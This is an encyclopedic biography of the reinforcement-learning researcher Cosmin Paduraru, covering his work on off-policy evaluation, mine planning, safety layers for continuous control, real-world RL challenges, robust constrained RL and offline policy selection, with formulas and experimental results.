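# Cosmin Paduraru: reinforcement learning research from McGill University to Google DeepMind

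## Studies in Bucharest, Edmonton and Montreal, and the doctorate on off-policy evaluation (to 2013)

Cosmin Paduraru (also written Păduraru) is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them, and at DeepMind he has concentrated on the control of physical systems. As a student he worked on something more basic. People often hold plenty of records of decisions that followed one rule, and would like to know how well another rule would have done. Estimating that from the records alone is the subject of his doctorate and of most of his early papers. (Ciprian Paduraru of the University of Bucharest, who also publishes on reinforcement learning, is a different person.)

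He earned a BSc in computer science, with a large share of mathematics, at the University of Bucharest. He then went to the University of Alberta in Edmonton, where Vadim Bulitko and Richard Sutton, co-author of a textbook on reinforcement learning, supervised his 2007 master's thesis. That year he began a PhD under Doina Precup in the Reasoning and Learning Lab at McGill University in Montreal. Joelle Pineau became co-supervisor a few years later, and McGill lists the co-supervision as an equal contribution. His doctoral thesis is dated 2013.

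dblp's *Cosmin Paduraru*, his entry in a bibliography of computer science, has four papers from these years. Three concern the evaluation of decision rules. The other, from 2007, is about predictive state representations, which describe a situation through predictions of what the system will observe next.

### Evaluating one policy with another policy's data

All of this work uses the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, a decision-maker observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it earns on average from a given starting state, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or, in open-ended problems, with later rewards counting for less.

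Over a horizon of $K$ steps the value of a policy $\pi$ obeys a recursion:

$$V_K(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{K-1}(s')\Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in $s'$. Someone who knows $R$ and $P$ can work backwards from the last step, which is called dynamic programming. Otherwise, they can run the policy many times and average the results.

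Off-policy evaluation is for cases where neither will do. The data come from a behaviour policy $b$, and the aim is the value of a different one, the target policy $\pi$. The usual correction is importance sampling, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sets out in its standard form. Each recorded sequence of states and actions gets a weight equal to its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The unknown workings of the world appear in both probabilities and cancel, which leaves

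$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{b(s_t,a_t)}$$

So the method needs no model of the environment, but the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. When that chance is small, the weights become very large.

### Recognizers and learned models

Paduraru's first paper, from his time in Edmonton, started from the problem of large weights. *Off-policy Learning with Options and Recognizers* (Precup, Paduraru and colleagues, 2005) proposed choosing the target policy so that such weights do not arise. Suppose that actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and that one wants the average outcome for actions between 0.7 and 0.9. A natural target policy treats the whole range evenly. If the behaviour policy hardly ever picked actions near 0.72 or 0.85, the few recorded cases there then receive enormous weights and swamp the rest.

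A recognizer is a filter $c(a)$ that equals 1 for permitted actions and 0 for all others. The target policy then becomes the behaviour policy restricted to what passes the filter:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{c(a)\,b(a)}{\mu},\qquad \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}=\frac{c(a)}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that an action from the behaviour policy passes. Every permitted action now has the same weight, $1/\mu$. The behaviour policy has dropped out apart from $\mu$, and one can estimate $\mu$ by counting the share of recorded actions that pass. Precup and colleagues proved that the variance of the one-step weights is $1/\mu-1$, and that no other policy confined to the same actions achieves less. If a fifth of actions pass, each counts five times and the variance is 4. A more permissive filter lowers it.

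They extended the idea to options, courses of action lasting several steps, such as picking up a cup. On average, their learning rule makes the same updates as if the data had come from the target policy. The method needs no knowledge of the behaviour policy when it groups states into cells and stores one value per cell; for more general approximations, they offered only a conjecture. Because the recognizer yields a policy that keeps the old policy's relative probabilities for the permitted actions, the method cannot be used to evaluate a new policy fixed in advance.

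The master's thesis took another route, which is to learn a model of the environment from the data and then plan inside the model. In it Paduraru (2007), in *Planning with Approximate and Learned Models of Markov Decision Processes*, first considered how much damage an inaccurate model can do. A theorem from joint work with Csaba Szepesvári compares two MDPs with the same discount factor $\gamma$, the number below 1 that shrinks each later reward. It bounds the gap between their best achievable values:

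$$\|V_1^*-V_2^*\|_\infty\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|R_1-R_2\|_\infty+\gamma\,\|V_2^*\|_\infty\,\max_a\sup_s\|P_1-P_2\|_1\Big)$$

If one MDP is the real world and the other is the learned model, the bracket adds the largest error in the rewards to the largest error in the transition probabilities, with the second scaled by how much reward is at stake. The factor in front is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so small modelling errors matter far more in problems where distant rewards count heavily.

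The thesis then compared two ways of drawing next states from a model where each state is a list of on/off features. Independent sampling draws each feature separately, so it can produce, for example, a level crossing with the barrier up and a train arriving. Cascade sampling draws the features in sequence, each conditional on those already drawn, so it can represent dependencies between them.

Paduraru tested the cascade and independent planners on a simulated navigation task, against a method that learned from experience without a model. Each ran 30 times for 100,000 steps. The cascade planner had the better policy on average from about step 200 to step 10,700, after which the model-free method overtook it. Over the last 10,000 steps, the model-free method needed 30.8 steps to reach the goal, compared with 33.6 for the cascade planner and 84 for the independent one. Paduraru attributed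 this to errors in the planners' models, which continue to limit their performance however much data they receive.

The model-based planners did better when the goal moved halfway through. The cascade planner completed 2.39 times as many episodes in the first 10,000 steps of the new task as in the first 10,000 of the old one, while the model-free method showed practically no gain (1.005). The 2.39 ratio somewhat overstates the planner's gain because it comes from a setting that learned the first task slowly; with the faster setting, the ratio was 1.45. Paduraru also noted that his planners had up to seven parameters to tune and that he had not compared them with other model-based planners.

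### Bounds on a policy's return

At McGill, Păduraru returned to the question of model error, this time by bounding a policy's value. Someone deciding whether to use a policy may prefer a guaranteed range to a single estimate. *A Framework for Computing Bounds for the Return of a Policy* (Păduraru, Precup and Pineau, 2012), written for a 2011 workshop, gave a way to compute such a range for finite horizons and continuous states. The method requires limits on where each action can lead, which may come from prior knowledge alone or combined with data. It divides the states into regions, keeps one bound for each region, and works backwards from the final step.

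Lipschitz continuity is one kind of prior knowledge that fits the framework. Here it means that the same action in two nearby states leads to nearby outcomes, with a known constant limiting the distance between them. Fonteneau and colleagues had published bounds of this type in 2009 and 2010. The McGill researchers showed that those bounds are a special case of their framework, and that other choices within it improve on them.

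### The 2012 comparison of estimators

By then researchers had several off-policy estimators to choose from but little evidence about which to use. Earlier comparisons had covered only single-decision problems. In *An Empirical Analysis of Off-policy Learning in Discrete MDPs* (2012), Păduraru, Precup, Pineau and Gheorghe Comănici compared five estimators on problems with many steps.

Per-trajectory importance sampling applies the weight $w$ to a whole recorded sequence. From $n_s$ recorded stretches of length $K$ that begin in state $s$, the estimate is

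$$\hat V_K(s)=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\pi(s_{i:j},a_{i:j})}{b(s_{i:j},a_{i:j})}\Big)\sum_{l=1}^{K}r_{i:l}$$

Per-step importance sampling, which the authors introduced in this form, corrects one decision at a time and lets a recursion do the rest. With $n_s$ now the number of visits to $s$, and $B(s,a)$ the recorded cases of action $a$ in that state:

$$\hat V_K(s)=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_a\frac{\pi(s,a)}{b(s,a)}\sum_{i\in B(s,a)}\big[r_i+\hat V_{K-1}(s'_i)\big]$$

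Both have a normalised version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n_s$. The model-based estimator makes no use of weights. It takes the average recorded reward $\hat R$ and the recorded transition frequencies $\hat P$, and puts them into the recursion for the true value:

$$\hat V_K(s)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)\Big[\hat R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{K-1}(s')\Big]$$

All five are consistent, which means they converge on the right answer with enough data. Only un-normalised per-trajectory sampling also has the strong theoretical advantage of being unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the right answer at any sample size.

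The main test was a model of the mallard population that the ecologist D. R. Anderson had built and checked against real data in 1975. The state is the number of adult birds and the number of ponds, both in millions. The action is the proportion of birds to harvest that year, and the reward is the number harvested. The number of ponds depends on random rainfall. Păduraru and colleagues divided the state space into 64 cells, with smaller cells where the population is close to zero, and estimated the transition probabilities between cells from 10 million simulated steps. They treated the resulting model as the truth against which to judge the estimators.

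Each year, a policy selected either no hunting or a 30 per cent harvest. The "discourage hunting" policy, which generated all the data, selected the harvest with probability 0.2 in every state. The "encourage hunting" policy selected it with probability 0.8 in every state. The "state-dependent hunting" policy selected it with probability 0.2 when birds or ponds were scarce and 0.8 otherwise.

These probabilities show how large the variance of whole-trajectory weights can be. If encourage hunting is the target policy, each year with a harvest multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each year without one multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The average factor is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, as an unbiased estimate requires, and the average squared factor is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 3.25. Neither policy depends on the state, so the years are independent and the mean squared weight over 20 years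 is 3.25<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>. A single weight therefore has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 130,000.

A typical 20-year record contains four harvests and has a weight of about 0.00000006. Only about one record in 390 has the ten or more harvests needed to reach a weight of 1, but these records account for over 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An analyst with a few hundred records will probably have at most one of these, and will usually get an estimate that is far too low.

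The experiments showed the same trouble under gentler conditions. With state-dependent hunting as the target and 500 recorded steps per batch, both un-normalised estimators had very large variance at horizons of more than a few steps. This happened even to the per-step version, which never multiplies out a whole trajectory, because its recursion compounds sampling errors. If a state where the target favours hunting has ten recorded visits and, by chance, four harvests instead of the expected two, the corrected shares add up to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 1.75 instead of 1. The recursion applies that inflation again every time it passes through the state, unless the estimator is normalised, which divides it out.

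The comparison continued with the two normalised estimators and the model-based one. Normalised per-trajectory sampling did worst in every setting, and its results were poorest when the target policy was "encourage hunting", which drives the population down into states that were rare in the recorded data. The normalised per-step estimator performed well throughout. Longer horizons made every method less accurate but did not change their order.

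The model-based estimator was often close behind, but when the records held no example of some action in some state, it had to fall back on a default of zero reward and no change of state. The default helped when "encourage hunting" was the target, and the model-based estimator beat the normalised per-step one. The authors attributed this to a lucky choice of default, because heavy hunting leaves few birds and true rewards close to zero. When they changed the default reward to 10, the estimator did noticeably worse.

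To examine this bias, they generated random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. The behaviour policy chose all actions equally often, while the target policy chose the first action 60 per cent of the time. This mismatch is milder (the mean squared factor is exactly 2 per step, or about a million over 20 steps), but the ranking was much the same. They then varied the number of actions from 2 to 10. With 500 recorded steps, the bias of the model-based estimator rose steeply as actions were added, because more state-action pairs had no data. With 2,000 steps, this effect largely disappeared, and all three methods responded similarly to the extra actions.

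Per-trajectory weighting was then a common way to evaluate treatments from clinical trials, and the authors guessed at two reasons why its weakness had attracted little notice there. First, such trials often have only two or three stages. With the hunting policies above, three steps give a mean squared weight of 34, which is tolerable. Second, epidemiologists tend to include past treatments in their description of the patient's state, which leaves less for the other methods to exploit. The authors thought an unbiased per-trajectory estimate might still be the better choice for short horizons.

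They acknowledged that both testbeds were discrete simulations and that real data would have been more convincing. But scoring the estimators requires knowing a new policy's true value, and in wildlife management nobody can easily run a policy for decades to find it. They had no formal analysis of the weighted estimators beyond a single step, and expected that closed formulas for the bias and variance might be difficult to obtain. Importance sampling also requires a fixed and known behaviour policy. If the action probabilities are estimated from the same data, the per-step estimator becomes the model-based one. The winning method therefore works only when the probabilities behind the original decisions are known, and historical records of hunting or medical care rarely include them.

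### The doctoral thesis and later estimators

Paduraru's doctoral thesis, *Off-policy evaluation in Markov decision processes* (2013), treats policy evaluation as one of the key problems in MDPs. Later researchers have cited it mainly on model-based estimation. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, cite it for the point that model-based estimators often beat the alternatives in practice, provided that the state description is exact and every state-action pair appears often enough in the data. They object that large problems seldom meet those conditions, so the analyst has to generalise from some states to others, which introduces bias that is hard to measure.

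Jiang and Li's own answer combines the two families. It begins with a model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct the error in that prediction:

$$V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma V_{\mathrm{DR}}'-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the weight for one step, $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ are the model's predictions before and after the choice of action, and $V_{\mathrm{DR}}'$ is the same estimate from the next step on. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. A good model keeps the term in brackets small, so a large weight adds less variance, although randomness in the rewards and transitions can still leave the variance high.

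Later theory has qualified the preference for per-step weights. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives conditions under which these weights have lower variance than whole-trajectory weights, so the advantage found in the mallard and random problems is common but depends on the problem. Mehrabi and Wager (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* that existing guarantees for doubly robust methods depend heavily on the assumption that the two policies visit states with frequencies within a bounded factor of each other. That assumption is less plausible for policies as different as encouraging and discouraging hunting.

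No single estimator has become the standard choice. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) wrote in *OPERA* that the best choice for a given task was still unclear. They combine several estimates instead of choosing one, using weights that minimise an error they estimate by resampling the data. They cite both of Paduraru's theses for model-based evaluation. Paduraru returned to the problem at DeepMind, in work on evaluating and selecting policies from recorded data.

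## From mine planning to DeepMind: safe exploration and constraints (2013–2021)

After his doctorate, Paduraru became a postdoctoral researcher in mining engineering at McGill, where he worked with Roussos Dimitrakopoulos in the COSMO Stochastic Mine Planning Laboratory. They studied how to decide, whenever a shovel starts on a new block of rock, whether to send the block to a crusher, to a leach pad (where the copper slowly dissolves out) or to waste.

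A common rule, the cut-off grade, sends blocks with more copper than a fixed threshold to the processing plant. An adaptive policy also depends on the state of the whole operation, such as how much material is already waiting at each crusher. Because it maps situations to destinations, it can respond to new information immediately, whereas a conventional optimised schedule must be recomputed. *Updating short-term material flow optimization in a mining complex with new information* (2016) describes how to compute such policies together with the extraction schedule. For a copper-gold deposit, these policies improved on simple heuristics.

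An earlier method of theirs had tied each decision to the block's place in a fixed extraction order. Paduraru and Dimitrakopoulos (2017), in *Responding to new information in a mining complex*, removed that restriction. They built an hour-by-hour simulation of a copper mine with two pits, ten shovels, four crushers, three plants and two leach pads. Neural networks took in the block's copper and arsenic content and the load at the possible destinations, and gave a probability for each destination. The training method, policy gradient, depends on an identity:

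$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_W\log p_W(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of decisions, $f(x)$ the resulting cash flow, and $p_W$ the probabilities from a network with weights $W$. The cash flow of a mine with queues and breakdowns is hard to differentiate, but the right-hand side requires only the gradient of the network's probabilities. Training then makes profitable decisions more likely.

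The comparison covered six months of simulated production. Paduraru and Dimitrakopoulos tuned the networks and the cut-off grades on ten simulations of the mine's geology and tested them on five others. The networks' median cash flow was 6.5 per cent higher than that of the cut-off grades. The gain seems to have come mostly from keeping the plants supplied, since a plant has fixed costs even when it is short of ore. When ore was scarce, the networks sent the plants poorer rock than the cut-off rule would have allowed, and they became more selective when rich ore was plentiful.

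The test was small, with only five geological simulations. The authors had no data on shovel breakdowns, so they chose the breakdown rates arbitrarily. They wrote that the model would need careful validation before anyone used it at a real mine. Paduraru and Dimitrakopoulos (2019) later published the work as a journal article.

The 2017 report, dated November, lists Paduraru's address as McGill. His first DeepMind paper, published in January 2018, lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind, so he had joined by then. He may have joined earlier, because a report can list the address where the research was done.

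### A safety layer for learning controllers

That first paper, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), was about safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without breaking safety limits in the process. The work was intended for systems such as robots and data-centre cooling. Its first author, Gal Dalal, was at both the Technion in Israel and DeepMind. The co-authors, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Matej Vecerik, Todd Hester, Paduraru and Yuval Tassa, were all at DeepMind.

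One approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system breaks a limit, but the learner then has to break the limit many times before the penalty changes its behaviour. Another is constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping one or more expected costs below set limits. Expected costs are averages, and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that limiting them is too weak for problems like collision avoidance, where a single violation can be catastrophic. Dalal and colleagues wanted every limit to hold in every state the system visits.

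Their method watches one or more safety signals, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. Before the reinforcement learning starts, a small neural network learns how actions change each signal. The model is linear in the action:

$$\bar c(s')\approx \bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the current signal, $\bar c(s')$ is the signal one step later, $a$ is the action, and $g(s)$ is the network's output, which gives the signal's sensitivity to each component of the action. These sensitivities can depend on the state in a complicated way, but within any one state the predicted effect is linear in the action. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions on recorded single steps.

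Such records need only contain the state, the action and the next state, without the action probabilities that importance sampling requires.

The second part is the safety layer, a calculation placed after the policy. If the policy proposes action $\mu$, the layer finds the closest action that keeps the predicted signal at or below its limit $C$:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-\mu\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+g^\top a\le C$$

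If the proposal already meets the limit, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the best action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, one forms the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L(a,\lambda)=\tfrac12\|a-\mu\|^2+\lambda\big(\bar c(s)+g^\top a-C\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a^*=\mu-\lambda g$. Substituting this into $\bar c(s)+g^\top a^*=C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

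$$\lambda^*=\left[\frac{\bar c(s)+g^\top\mu-C}{g^\top g}\right]^+,\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda^* g$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit.

Suppose the policy proposes an action of 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.5, the current signal is 0.7 and the limit is 1.0. The predicted signal is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1, which is 0.1 over the limit. The multiplier is 0.1/0.5² = 0.4, so the layer subtracts 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the corrected action is 0.6. The predicted signal is then 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.0.

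When there are several limits, the layer calculates a multiplier for each and applies only the largest. This gives the exact solution as long as no more than one limit restricts the corrected action. The calculation takes about three lines of code.

### Tests on the ball and the spaceship

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target along a line or inside a cube, and the action set its velocity. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena, and the action set its thrust, so momentum mattered. Touching a boundary ended the episode. The layer used limits slightly inside the real ones. For example, it kept the ball between 0.1 and 0.9 when the true range was 0 to 1.

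The team trained agents with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard method for continuous actions. They ran it alone, with the safety layer, and with a penalty near the boundaries, trying six widths of penalty zone for each task. They ran each version with ten different random seeds and followed every training episode with an evaluation episode.

With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the ten runs of the four tasks. With the penalty, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every width tested, and the best width differed from task to task. The layer also sped up learning. On the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned a reasonable policy, since the others kept hitting walls before they could find the target. The penalty made results on these tasks worse.

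Dalal and colleagues counted zero violations on these tasks in their experiments. They proved that the formula gives the smallest correction if the linear model is right and at most one constraint is active. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it describes the method as having guaranteed zero violations. The count excludes the preparatory phase, in which 1,000 episodes of random actions per task supplied the data for the model, and some of those episodes could end at a boundary. Dalal and colleagues compared this phase to real plants, where a cautious backup controller takes over before anything dangerous happens.

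The random actions were important. When the team instead held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Logs from a real plant, where operators avoid unusual actions, might have the same weakness. The team left other kinds of data for later study.

### How well the assumptions hold

Paduraru and his coauthors defended linearity by pointing to aircraft design and other fields where engineers successfully use linear approximations of nonlinear systems. They had also tried an unrestricted neural network model of the signal. It corrected unsafe actions, but each correction required a slow, carefully tuned numerical search.

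Some limits are curved, though, and a single straight boundary cannot describe them. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a drone whose permitted accelerations form an ellipse, so the acceleration allowed in one direction depends on the acceleration in the other. The polynomial layer kept every applied acceleration within the ellipse, to numerical precision, even while about two thirds of the accelerations proposed by the policy fell outside it. When data were scarce, training with the layer in place helped the drone reach its goal (102 arrivals, compared with 60 when the layer was added only after training). With more data, adding the layer after training worked better.

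Dalal and colleagues justified assuming a single active constraint by noting that a moving object usually has one nearest obstacle. Corners caused no problems in the tests. They suggested merging constraints where necessary, for instance by treating the smaller of two wall distances as one signal, or checking every combination when only a few constraints can be active together.

Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, used the second approach for a simulated quadrotor. Their layer has five constraints on three torques, which leaves 26 combinations to check at each step. It produced no violations on the flight path used in training. But when the quadrotor started far from that path, its roll reached 99.9 degrees against a limit of 60, and violations lasted up to nine steps in a row. These failures occurred even though the solver handled the constraints exactly and found an action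 meeting all five every time.

The one-step lookahead is the most serious weakness. The braking distance from speed $v$ with deceleration $b$ is $v^2/2b$, so a safety margin of width $m$ is enough only at speeds up to $\sqrt{2bm}$. A faster vehicle can be within the limit now and unable to avoid violating it a moment later. Dalal and colleagues acknowledged that guaranteeing safety this way might be impossible in general, but argued that the physical systems they had in mind respond quickly enough for one or a few corrections to work if the limits have some slack.

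Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, call one-step limits myopic for walking robots, since a bad foothold may not cause a fall until several steps later. They kept nearly the same closed-form correction but applied it to a network's prediction of whether the robot will stay up over a longer period. The layer prevents actions that would lower this prediction too far. On a simulated four-legged robot, looking 25 steps ahead (half a second) worked best. Looking 50 steps ahead made the network harder to train and often too cautious.

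The safety layer can also make learning harder. In the worked example, proposals of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 all become 0.6 and receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate that 0.8 was closer to safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They found that it does more harm when the learning algorithm differentiates through the safety layer than when it treats the layer as part of the environment. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction helps, and with suitable remedies, differentiating through the layer can match or beat treating it as part of the environment.

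### The challenges of real-world reinforcement learning

Safety limits are only one of the things that separate a physical plant from a simulated game. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, tried to measure the others as well. Gabriel Dulac-Arnold was at Google Research in Paris. Nir Levine and Daniel Mankowitz of DeepMind were equal first authors with him, and Paduraru, Jerry Li, Sven Gowal and Todd Hester were the other co-authors. Hester had done the work while at DeepMind. According to dblp, the journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2021 under a different title. It names nine challenges:

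1. learning on a live system from little data
2. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards
3. large numbers of state and action variables
4. constraints that the system should rarely or never violate
5. hidden or changing conditions, such as wear and faulty sensors
6. several objectives at once, or a poorly specified one
7. choosing actions fast enough for the system
8. learning from fixed logs of another controller
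9. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system

The team built a public test suite, realworldrl-suite, that can add most of these difficulties in adjustable amounts. It extends the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that Tassa and others released in 2018. The main experiments used four tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. The team trained two leading algorithms, D4PG (an improved DDPG) and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes on each task with five random seeds.

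When each difficulty was tested alone, both algorithms coped with long delays in the reward on every task except the humanoid, but delays in observations or actions soon hurt them. Irrelevant extra state variables did little damage. Sensors that dropped out did more harm than sensors that froze at their last value.

The team tried adding a reward for satisfying constraints to the task reward. Violations fell quickly as the constraint reward was given more weight, but too much weight ruined task performance. The team also warned against leaving safety to an external monitor, because a learner trained without information about the constraints may come to rely on the monitor to intervene. The same concern applies to a safety layer.

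They then combined the difficulties, leaving out safety constraints and multiple objectives. The easy version had delays of three steps in observations and actions and ten in rewards, modest noise, occasional sensor faults, ten irrelevant variables and small changes to the body itself. Each of these alone had left performance close to its best. The average scores, out of a possible 1,000, were as follows:

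| Task | Algorithm | None added | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart and pole | D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| | DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| Walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| | DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot | D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| | DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |
| | DMPO | 788 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

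The collapse at the easy level is the most informative result, since testing one difficulty at a time would not have predicted it. The scores are for unmodified standard algorithms, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not try to adapt them, for example by adding a memory of recent actions to deal with delays.

### Keeping to limits when the model is wrong

Two of these difficulties make each other worse. A controller may respect its limits in the simulator where it learned and break them on a real machine with a longer arm or a worn joint. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, had already trained policies to do well under the worst of several simulated conditions, but without safety constraints. Paduraru was a co-author of the sequel, which added them. In it, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in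 *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, proposed this objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{p\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}^{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{p'\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}^{p',\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\beta$$

$\mathcal P$ is a set of possible versions of the environment, $r_t$ the reward, $c_t$ the safety cost and $\beta$ the limit. The policy should maximize reward in the version worst for reward, while keeping the cost within the limit in the version worst for cost. These can be different versions, so the objective covers a combination of worst cases that may not occur together in any single environment. This objective is called R3C, for robust return, robust constraint. A second objective, RC, uses the worst case only for the cost.

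During training, the policy acts in the ordinary simulator. At every step, the program also computes what the same action would have led to in three altered versions of the simulator, for instance with a different pole length. It estimates future reward from the worst of these outcomes, and future cost in the same way. A multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and it rises whenever the estimated worst-case cost is above $\beta$.

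The team tested the policies on six tasks, each with nine or ten altered environments not used in training. Averaged over all of them, R3C raised DMPO's return from 599 to 752 and cut its average overshoot (the amount by which cost exceeded the limit) from 0.19 to 0.10. With D4PG, the return rose from 673 to 734 and the overshoot fell from 0.18 to 0.10. D4PG's gain in return is smaller than the spread of the results, so its fall in overshoot is the firmer finding. The fall came from the robust constraint, since RC reduced D4PG's overshoot to 0.11, while making only the return robust left it at 0.17.

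An overshoot of 0.10 is still large, because the limit was 0.1 or 0.115 in the tasks that the paper presents in detail. The method also controls an average cost and lets the learner exceed the limit while learning, so it would not replace a safety layer on a machine that must never cross a threshold.

The results also depend on which altered environments are used for training. Mankowitz and colleagues noted that practitioners usually choose these by hand, based on their knowledge of the system. On one walking task, the robust policies kept their costs far below the limit, which they took as a sign that the method can be too cautious. With D4PG, a milder variant that averages the return over the environments but still uses the worst-case cost came close to R3C overall, with a return of 723 and an overshoot of 0.12. It did less well when the changes to the environment were large.

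## Learning and choosing policies from recorded data (2020–2022)

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded data, with no new interaction. It suits systems where trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous. As the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the difficulty is that a policy has to be judged by how it performs when someone runs it. If nobody may run it until there is reason to think it is good, someone has to estimate its performance from the recorded data. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it was the subject of Paduraru's doctorate.

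Paduraru's 2012 study used a problem with 64 states and two actions. By 2020, the policies were neural networks that controlled simulated bodies with dozens of joints, sometimes using only camera images.

In 2020 Caglar Gulcehre, Paduraru and many colleagues released RL Unplugged, a collection of logged data with a fixed evaluation protocol, to give researchers a shared way to compare methods on such problems. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), it covers Atari games, the DeepMind Control Suite, locomotion tasks and the real-world challenges that Paduraru had helped to define. According to *Replay across Experiments* (2023), one of the harder datasets has 3,000 episodes of a humanoid learning to run, and two others have 1,500 episodes each of an arm inserting a ball or a peg. The creators removed two thirds of the successful episodes from the arm datasets to keep the tasks from being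 too easy.

### Ranking policies without running them

Offline methods depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the size of the network. Researchers usually chose these by running the resulting policies and keeping the best, which defeats the purpose of learning offline. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) studied how to choose them from the recorded data alone. Tom Le Paine and Paduraru contributed equally.

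They proposed training many policies with different settings, calculating a score for each from the recorded data, and running only the top few. To test this, they trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks, then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value. They trained the policies with three algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions. Critic Regularized Regression (CRR) also imitates them, but gives more weight to those with a high estimated value. D4PG chooses actions with the highest estimated value, even if they are far from those in the data.

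The scores came from a critic, a network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. All three algorithms produced a critic during training, but the critics overestimated nearly every policy. D4PG's did so the most, because its policy is trained to choose actions with high predicted reward, including those whose prediction is too high, and offline training has no trials that would reveal the error. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies appeared to be the best but were actually the worst.

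Paine and colleagues therefore trained a new critic for each finished policy, using fitted Q evaluation (FQE). This method holds the policy $\pi$ fixed and, for each recorded step, moves the prediction $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the recorded next state. FQE uses the same kind of recursion as Paduraru's early work, but needs neither a model of the environment nor the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

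The new critics overestimated much less. The most reliable score was their average prediction at the start of an episode. For behaviour cloning and CRR, this score's rank correlation with the actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks (1 is a perfect ranking). The best of the five top-scoring policies was often almost as good as the best candidate overall. The ranking remained poor for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, so the method works best when the candidates stay close to the recorded behaviour.

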